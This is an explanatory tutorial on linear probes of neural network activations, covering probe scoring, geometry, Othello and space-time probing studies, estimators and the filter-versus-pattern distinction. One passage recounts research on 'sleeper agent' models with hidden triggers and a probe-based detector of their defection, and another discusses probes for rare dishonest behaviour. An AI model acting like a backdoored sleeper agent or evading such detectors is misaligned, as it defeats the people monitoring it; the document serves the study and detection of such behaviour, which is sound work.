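# Linear probes of neural networks and the constraints that make their results interpretable

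## What a linear probe is and what its result can claim

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network to test whether a property of the input can be easily read from them. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a statement. If the property is a number, such as a date, the probe is a linear regressor instead. Training the probe does not change the network.

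The method is about a decade old. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names two papers from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first to train classifiers on word vectors in this way. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. Researchers have disagreed for most of the time since about what a probe's high accuracy proves about the network.

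### Layers, tokens and activations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation for that input. An activation with d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, and probing relies on this geometric picture.

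Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token position. At every layer two components update that vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each position on its own. Both add their result to what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the update at layer l is

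h′ = h(l−1) + attention(h(l−1)), and then h(l) = h′ + MLP(h′).

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this running total by its standard name, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers, in which whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A probe can therefore find a property at layer 20 merely because layer 3 added it and no layer since has removed it.

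Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 residual-stream vectors, or about 13 million numbers. Each token position in such a model can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Researchers who probe for a property of an entire prompt therefore often use the activation at that position.

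### The probe and its score

For a property with two values, say true (y = 1) and false (y = 0), the usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and b is the bias, a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any score z to a number between 0 and 1 that can be used as a probability. With w = (3, 4), b = −8 and a toy activation h = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which w becomes a matrix with one row per output. For more than two classes, the sigmoid is replaced by a softmax function, which turns several scores into probabilities that sum to one. Regression needs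 neither function.

To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the frozen network, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b to reduce the prediction error. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out data, which was not used for fitting.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the cut-off (usually a probability of 0.5) and on how common each class is. For example, if 95% of the statements in a test set are true, a probe that always answers "true" is 95% accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on neither. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting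 half. A probe that scores every positive example above every negative one has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is 3/5, or 0.6. A researcher who reports only one of these numbers will miss that the ranking is decent but the cut-off is badly placed.

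### The geometry, in two dimensions

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives its direction, here (0.6, 0.8). The inner product w·h is the product of the lengths of w and h and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. Dividing w·h by the length of w therefore gives how far h extends along the direction of w. For w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), this is 10/5 = 2.

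The probe's score depends on nothing else about h. The activation (−2, 4) lies elsewhere in the plane, but its inner product with (3, 4) is also 10, so it gets the same score. A binary probe uses only one direction in the space. A probe with several outputs uses a subspace, which is the set of all vectors you can build by scaling and adding some chosen directions. In the plane, a line through the origin is a subspace. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a subspace can have any number of dimensions up to 4,096.

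A rotation moves vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. For example, a quarter turn anticlockwise takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which still has length 5. Here "rotation" also includes reflections, which preserve lengths and angles too. An affine map is a linear map (multiplication by a matrix) followed by a shift, so the score w·h + b is an affine map of h with a single number as output.

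Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful, and it makes sense to look for directions at arbitrary angles. Neurons inside the feed-forward blocks are more likely to be meaningful on their own because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, a nonlinear function acts on each of those coordinates separately, which breaks the rotational symmetry.

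Most matrices do more than rotate. Multiplying a vector by the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (−2, −1) is the same as turning it clockwise by 45°, stretching it by a factor of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, and then turning it clockwise by another 45°. For example, the first turn takes (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), the stretch takes it to (4.24, 0), and the last turn takes it to (3, −3), which matches direct multiplication by M. The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), so the first turn puts it on the vertical axis, where the stretch factor is 1. It ends at (−1, −1) with its length unchanged.

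Every real matrix breaks up like this into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. This is the singular value decomposition, and the stretch factors, here 3 and 1, are the singular values. If the matrix is not square, the middle step also drops coordinates or adds zeros. In a rotation, every singular value is 1.

A general square matrix can do more than a rotation only because it can also stretch space. If two classes of activation differ by 0.01 along one axis and vary by 1 along another, a linear map can magnify the first axis a thousandfold, which makes the difference between the classes 10, larger than the variation along the second axis.

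### Readable, in a direction, used

Researchers have made three claims of very different strength when a probe for some property scores well on held-out data.

The weakest claim is that the property is readable, meaning that a linear probe can predict it from the activations at this layer and token position. A high score on held-out data is direct evidence for this. A low score does not show that the property is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as the file's raw hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture. Similarly, no layer of a network can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, yet their linear probes on image classifiers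 did better at deeper layers because the form of the information improves with depth.

A stronger claim is that the property lies in the particular direction or subspace that the probe found. A good score is weak evidence for this, because many directions may score almost equally well. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. The team built a detector from the average difference between activations on a generic question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The question had no link to the trigger, but the detector still picked out the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. The detector could therefore be useful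 as an alarm, but its high score doesn't establish that this one direction is the model's representation of defection.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that its output depends on the property as represented in those activations. A probe score alone cannot establish this. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to the two-step procedure, in which the network is trained first and the probe then learns a separate task on its activations, so the probe's training does not involve the network's original task. He adds that early work largely assumed that networks use the properties probes can read from their activations.

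A sorting office shows how information can be readable without being used. Each envelope has the recipient's postcode on the front and the sender's town on the back. Anyone who turns the envelopes over can report the sender's town with near-perfect accuracy, but the sorting machine uses only the postcode. Covering the sender's address therefore doesn't change where a letter goes, while covering the postcode does. The postmark may also reveal the sender's town, so reading the town from the back of the envelope doesn't show that the information is only there.

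A linear probe can read information from a network that the network does not appear to use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers (two layers, one attention head each) to predict the closing brackets in strings such as ([{}]). A linear probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the depth directions from the activations while the network ran did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 0.014.

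This result does not quite show that the depth and distance directions are unused, because in further tests Sharma and colleagues found signs that the attention mechanism uses them to compute where to attend. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an ablation that changes nothing may only mean that the network holds the same information elsewhere.

Knowing the probe's direction also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements. It splits the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many candidate directions, only a few of which are active at once. The features most aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Features chosen by how they activate as well as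 by alignment flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as those chosen by alignment alone.

Similar distinctions appear in a three-part definition by Park and colleagues (2024), which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The three parts are that pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ along a shared subspace; that a linear probe can measure the concept; and that adding a vector to the activations can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three parts coincide under a suitably chosen inner product, but only for a model's final layer, so they still need to be separated in earlier layers, where most probing happens. Lee and colleagues also argue that any claim of these kinds is well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, definition of the feature and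 dataset.

### Why the probe has to be simple

All three claims are about the network, so a probe's result doesn't support them if the probe computes the property itself. A large image classifier attached to the raw pixels of a photograph will find the lion, but that doesn't show that the pixels represent lions. Most researchers prefer linear probes because they can compute much less, but a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can still fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 typical examples, including random labels. Some researchers reject the preference for simplicity. Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold about a property. They are right about information, but the raw input always holds at least as much of it as any layer, so the estimate reveals little about what the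 network has done with the input. How much freedom a probe can have before its score describes the probe more than the network, and whether a linear map already has too much because it can stretch the activation space, depends on which of the three claims the researcher wants to defend.

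## What linear probes have recovered, and how label, layer and token position decide it

Researchers have used linear probes to read syntax trees from the language model BERT, the truth of statements from newer models, and the position of the pieces on a game board. Each result depends on the layer, the label and, in a language model, the token position that the researcher chose before fitting the probe. These choices can matter more than the design of the probe. On a small network trained on the board game Othello, labelling the same information differently cut a linear probe's error from 25% to 0.4%.

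### Layer

Alain and Bengio trained probes on the network's own task, classifying images, and compared layers. One of their networks was ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks and was already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Each block outputs a stack of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers covering the image. Alain and Bengio pooled each grid into a single number to keep the probes small. The table gives the share of held-out images that the probes misclassified.

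| Probe location | Channels | Error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

Deeper probes also had more input features, which could account for some of the improvement but not all of it. Blocks 8 to 13 all have 1,024 channels, yet error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across them, and it didn't fall between blocks 7 and 8, where the number of channels doubles.

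A second network, Inception v3, had layers with up to 426,320 activations, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 of them chosen at random. Error again fell steadily with depth. Sampling made the probes the same size, but the comparison still favoured small layers, because 1,000 activations are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320.

In their smallest experiment, on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Random weights followed by a simple nonlinearity can make a property easier to read, so a probe's score at a given layer means little without the score from an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

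Probing every layer can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the network's score. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, too deep to train normally, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network then learned its task, but the probes found no useful signal in the skipped layers.

The best layer for a linear probe depends on the label. In an image classifier, the last layer feeds a linear classifier for the image class, so training pushes the network to represent the class linearly there. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for other properties in language models often do best in the middle layers. In one study of six properties, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, probes on a 28-layer model worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

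### Label

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the squares played, one token per move, with no board states or rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

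Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time on the trained network and 26.7% on an untrained copy, so training had apparently helped it little. A small nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with about 26% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

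In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of black, white or empty. Their best linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games. With the old labels, their linear probes never got above 75.0%.

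If you know whose turn it is, you can work out a disc's colour from whether it belongs to the player to move, and vice versa, but a linear map can't convert one labeling into the other. For a disc on a given square, let m be +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. If the activation holds m along one direction and t along another, a linear probe can only compare a weighted sum, a·m + b·t, with a cut-off, and no choice of weights and cut-off gives the right colour in all four cases.

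| | Black's turn | White's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own disc | black, score a + b | white, score a − b |
| Opponent's disc | white, score −a + b | black, score −a − b |

The two black scores sum to zero, and so do the two white scores. If a cut-off had both black scores above it and both white scores below it, the black scores would have the larger sum, so no such cut-off exists. A nonlinear probe can easily separate the two colours. For example, the absolute value of m + t is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

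Empty squares don't have this problem, which probably explains why the black/white probes did as well as they did. On average, about 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that identified every empty square and picked colours at random for the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

The same argument suggests that a black/white probe fitted only on Black's turns should work, because t is then constant and colour and ownership coincide. The probe failed because its training data mixed token positions where the same direction represents opposite colours.

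Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced errors from 2.72 per position to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more elaborate edits, which used the nonlinear probe, left 0.12. This is good evidence that the network uses the board as the linear probe reads it, although the network doesn't rely only on the board to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board.

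Later work extended the result to standard language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and they found that the features were highly similar across models.

### Place, time and the choice of token

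In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether ordinary language models represent the real world, rather than a small artificial one like Othello. They ran news headlines and the names of places, dead historical figures and creative works through the Llama-2 models. They then fitted linear regressions on the activation at the last token of each to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for the rest.

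The table gives their results at 60% of the way through the layers. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. The last two columns give proximity error, the share of other names whose predicted positions are closer to a name's true position than its own predicted position is. Random predictions give 0.5. In the "held out" column, the probe's training data left out the whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year that the test names came from.

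| Dataset | 7B model, linear R² | 70B model, linear R² | 70B model, nonlinear R² | 70B proximity error, normal split | 70B proximity error, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places, US | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places, New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
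| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons did hardly any better than linear ones, and sometimes worse. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

The held-out column addresses a problem with the label. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate yes-or-no direction for each country. A linear probe could still score well on a world map by multiplying each direction by the latitude of that country's centre and adding up the results. But it would have learned those latitudes from its labels, so it would have none to use for a country missing from its training data.

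When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries, the error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probe tended to place the held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model represents position, because it might instead represent a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cuts across national borders. The probes for dates generalized much better.

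In the same study, Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the publication dates of headlines from Llama-2's activations, using either the last token of the headline or a full stop added after it. The full stop gave notably better predictions, and no other change to the input helped as much. Probing only the last token would have underestimated how much about the date can be read from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model gathers a summary of a sentence at the full stop that ends it.

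Probe scores also depend on the prompt. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them by more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. Asking for the latitude and longitude made almost no difference.

### Spatial scenes and curved features

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied scenes described in a model's prompt rather than facts it learned in training. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations, and probed for the relation at the last token before the full stop. Linear probes reached an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24 on objects absent from the probes' training data.

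This result is less impressive than it looks, because every sentence states the relation. The probe only has to detect which of six phrases appeared earlier, and attention could have carried that information forward without the model representing the scene.

The geometry of the probes is a more demanding test. If the model had a spatial map, the probe directions for "above" and "below" should be opposite. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96 at layer 24, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind only 0.11. The scores rose to between 0.98 and 1.00 after Tehenan and colleagues projected the probe directions onto their principal components, the few axes along which they differ most. Such axes favour opposites, so part of the increase may be an artefact of the projection.

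Tehenan and colleagues then added the projected directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials, or 74.3%. "Above", "below" and "left" worked every time, while "in front" worked in 62 of 100 trials and "behind" in 5. They suggest that phrases spread over several tokens are harder to steer, but "behind" is a single word. The model clearly uses some of these directions, but the evidence for a full three-dimensional map is much weaker.

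All these studies fix the label in advance, as a year, a latitude or a relation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fits the label along with the probe. For release dates, his method looks for a function f of the year and a linear probe w·h + b that agree as closely as possible:

minimise the sum of (f(year) − w·h − b)² over all the training works, plus penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in f.

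Without another condition, f could be zero everywhere and a probe with zero weights would match it perfectly. Modell therefore requires f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. He then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. Finally, he estimates the direction in which the activations move as each function changes. Together, these movements trace a curve through activation space as the year advances.

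Modell used 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, with half held out, and found several functions of the year that could be read linearly from Llama 2-7b, some more accurately than the year itself. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the functions roughly separated the decades. For places in the United States, many of the corresponding functions picked out individual states. A plain regression on the year measures only how well one function fits, so it misses most of the structure.

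Modell also showed that moving activations along the curve changes the year the model gives when it completes a prompt about a release date, so the model appears to use the curve. But his derivation assumes that the year is statistically independent of everything else in the activation, and release dates are surely correlated with things like musical genre.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the newest model in Tehenan and colleagues' extra experiments is the small Qwen3-1.7B. These scores come from small or ageing open models and may not carry over to the largest models of 2026.

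### Why properties become readable by a linear map

A transformer has many nonlinear steps, so it is not obvious why weighted sums of its activations should reveal so much. One explanation is that the standard way of training a model to predict the next token favours linear structure. According to Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed this for the last layer only.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer an explanation from the architecture. They make four assumptions about a transformer:

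- Every layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- Attention copies information between positions through a fixed matrix.
- The same weights apply at every position.
- A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token.

They call a property communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and some weighted sum of such a matrix's outputs gives the property's value in every context.

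Their main theorem has a short proof. If W is the matrix and φ the weights, the weighted sum φ·(Wh) equals w·h, where w is a vector that depends only on W and φ. Two contexts with the same value of the property have the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the activation that carries the property therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

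The theorem cannot explain why any property becomes linearly readable, because it defines a communicable property as one that already is. It is more useful as the conditional claim that if a later part of the network depends on a property and reads it only through a fixed matrix, earlier layers have to supply that property in linear form. This is plausible for whatever attention copies and for whatever determines the next token. It is much less plausible for the feed-forward blocks, which apply a nonlinear function, or for the part of attention that determines which positions are attended to. Saurez and colleagues say that their result may not hold for that part of attention.

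Their best evidence comes from a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the final matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs with different random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. The network can evidently solve the task without making the answer linearly readable when no later layer needs it to be.

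A second prediction was less successful. If a property has one fixed direction, the activation for a word naming it, such as "France", should point along that direction and help classify "the country of the Eiffel Tower" without a trained probe. In LLaMA3-8B this worked for 83% of prompts about five countries and 52% of prompts about six emotions. These figures are for the best single attention head on each task, so they overstate how well the method works.

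How often facts appear in the training data also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who could model the relation between a country and its capital with a linear map, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. Merullo and colleagues traced the difference to how often the pairs occur together in training text. This is a correlation, and Lee and colleagues consider the cause unsettled.

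### Days on a circle

In the strongest version of the linear view, every feature a network uses has its own direction. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. Other researchers have found numbers arranged along a spiral in models doing two-digit addition.

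Whether a linear probe works on a circular representation depends on the label. If the seven days are equally spaced around a unit circle, day k, counted from 0, has coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). A probe for "Wednesday" can use the direction from the centre to Wednesday. Wednesday then scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Wednesday from every other day.

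A linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 0 to 6, can reach an R² of at most 0.66, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0 between neighbouring points on the circle. A linear probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" also fails, because no straight line separates those three points from the other four. As in Othello, the activations contain all the information needed for every label, but only some of the labels are linear functions of the activations.

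The circle is consistent with Saurez and colleagues' theorem, which allows a property with seven values a subspace of up to six dimensions and guarantees a single direction only for properties with two values. They acknowledge that they cannot say when a subspace reduces to one direction. But the circle undermines the claim that a successful probe has found the single direction for a property. The Wednesday probe works perfectly, but its direction overlaps with those for Tuesday and Thursday, and removing it would still leave the seven days at seven different points along a line.

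## Fitting the probe and reading its weights

Two researchers can fit linear probes to the same activations and labels, reach the same accuracy, and get weight vectors that point in very different directions. This is because a probe's weights depend on the estimator, the penalty and the scaling of the data as well as on the network. The difference doesn't matter if the researchers claim only that the property can be read from the activations. It becomes a problem when they call the weight vector "the truth direction", compare it with another probe's, or add it to the activations to change what the model does.

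### Four estimators

Most linear probes are fit with one of four estimators. For a property with two values, let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the two classes and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The covariance matrix Σ has each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off it. Σ_within is the covariance matrix computed after subtracting each class's average from its activations, so it leaves out the difference between the class averages.

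The simplest estimator is the difference of means, w = δ, which needs no search or penalty. One version, the mass-mean probe, puts the score δ·h through a sigmoid. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) traces it to Marks and Tegmark. The difference of means is the best linear readout only if, within each class, the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts.

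Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for unequal and correlated variation:

w = Σ_within⁻¹ δ.

The inverse covariance matrix reduces the probe's weight along directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, and increases it along directions in which they vary little. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix, no classifier does better. But in 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Researchers then regularize the estimate, for instance by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix.

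Ridge regression treats the label as a number. It minimises

the average of (y − w·h − b)², plus λ|w|²,

where λ sets how heavily the fit penalises large weights. The solution is w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, where c lists the covariance of each coordinate with y. This is the natural choice for a date or a latitude, and one matrix inversion serves any number of labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how language models represent words and their inflections, solved a ridge probe in this closed form with λ = 0.01.

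Logistic regression has no closed form. With y = ±1 it minimises

the average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))), plus λ|w|².

Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the activation, so the activations need not be Gaussian. The penalty is essential when a hyperplane separates the training classes, which one nearly always can when dimensions outnumber examples. Doubling the weights of such a hyperplane always lowers the logistic loss, so without a penalty the weights grow forever.

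| Estimator | Weights | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | δ | The aim is the direction in which the classes differ, or examples are few |
| LDA | Σ_within⁻¹δ | Examples far outnumber dimensions, or the matrix is shrunk |
| Ridge regression | (Σ + λI)⁻¹c | The label is a number, or there are many labels |
| Logistic regression | Numerical search | The label is a class and the aim is to predict it |

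The penalty also affects the direction. For two classes, c is parallel to δ, so ridge regression gives the same direction as LDA when λ is near zero and the difference of means when λ is very large. Logistic regression also moves toward the difference of means as its penalty grows, at least when the classes are the same size. A researcher who tunes λ for accuracy is therefore also choosing where the probe's direction falls between two quite different vectors.

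Few studies compare the estimators directly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared difference of means, LDA and logistic regression on Llama-3.3-70B. They chose logistic regression based on how well probes trained on one kind of true and false statement worked on other kinds.

Training data can also be very lopsided. Someone looking for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of normal examples and three bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this with spam emails and with a benchmark of dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, keeping all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average over a balanced training set. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. On spam in text messages rather than emails, the extra negatives slightly lowered the share that the probes caught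 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Their linear probes used logistic regression with classes weighted to count equally and a penalty fixed in advance at C = 1, because three positive examples were too few to set any aside for tuning. In scikit-learn, the Python library behind many probes, C is the inverse of the penalty strength and multiplies the loss summed over examples. The same C is therefore a weaker penalty on a larger dataset, and two studies that both report C = 1 may have penalised their probes very differently.

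### Filters and patterns

Suppose unit 1 of a network carries y + n and unit 2 carries n, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and n is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves y, so a probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the label exactly.

The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only along (1, 0). Unit 2 has the same distribution for both labels, yet the perfect probe gives it a weight as large as unit 1's, with the opposite sign. This is because unit 2 contains only the noise that is added to unit 1, so subtracting it recovers the label. A probe that reads only along (1, 0) predicts the sign of y + n. When y = 1, this is correct if n is greater than −1, which happens about 63% of the time.

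Neuroscientists encountered this problem before language model researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give nearly the same example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where a heartbeat is the noise in one recording channel and a second channel measures only the heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who took a classifier's large weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

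A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal, and a pattern is the direction in which the signal appears in the data. In the toy network, (1, −1) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel everything else, so its weights reflect both.

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the channel without label information gets the larger weight. The two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the two channels are negatively correlated within each class. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two has weights proportional to (1, 2) and a correlation of 0.92. So neither the size nor the sign of a weight shows whether a channel carries information about the label.

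The same thing can happen to a probe that takes in activations from several layers or tokens at once. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier given brain activity from before and after a stimulus, which may put heavy weight on the "before" interval only to subtract a baseline. Likewise, a large weight on layer 5 in a multi-layer probe is not evidence that the property is present at layer 5.

A filter can be turned into its pattern. For a probe with one output, the formula of Haufe and colleagues reduces to

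a = Σw / (variance of the score w·h).

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one unit and the probe's score. In the toy network, Σ has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), so Σ times (1, −1) is (10 − 9, 9 − 9) = (1, 0). Dividing by the score's variance, which is 1, gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

The filter and the pattern are parallel if all units are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Language model activations are far from meeting this condition. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that they effectively occupy fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions.

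For LDA and unpenalised least squares, the pattern is exactly parallel to δ, so a researcher can skip the conversion and subtract the class averages. For logistic regression the two aren't guaranteed to be parallel, but in practice they are close. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the probe's pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models, while the median cosine between the weight vector and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. Two random vectors in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the weights were related to the pattern but far from parallel to it.

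The weight vectors were also less stable than the patterns and the differences of means. Each probe was trained five times on different parts of the data. The median cosine between the least similar pair of the five was 0.82 for Llama's weight vectors and 0.84 for Qwen's, compared with 0.99 for the other two.

The toy network shows how the penalty moves ridge regression between the two. Its weights work out as proportional to (9 + λ, −9).

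| Penalty λ | Weights, rescaled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 100% |
| 1 | (1, −0.9) | 99.96% |
| 9 | (1, −0.5) | 75% |
| 81 | (1, −0.1) | 64% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 63% |

### Which direction for which job

The filter is the right choice for detecting a property, but the pattern usually makes more sense for finding where the property appears or for changing it. Adding 2 × (1, 0) to a toy activation with y = −1 gives exactly the activation the network would have produced for y = +1 with the same noise. Adding (1, −1) raises the probe's score by the same amount, but it also changes unit 2, so any later component that reads n gets the wrong value.

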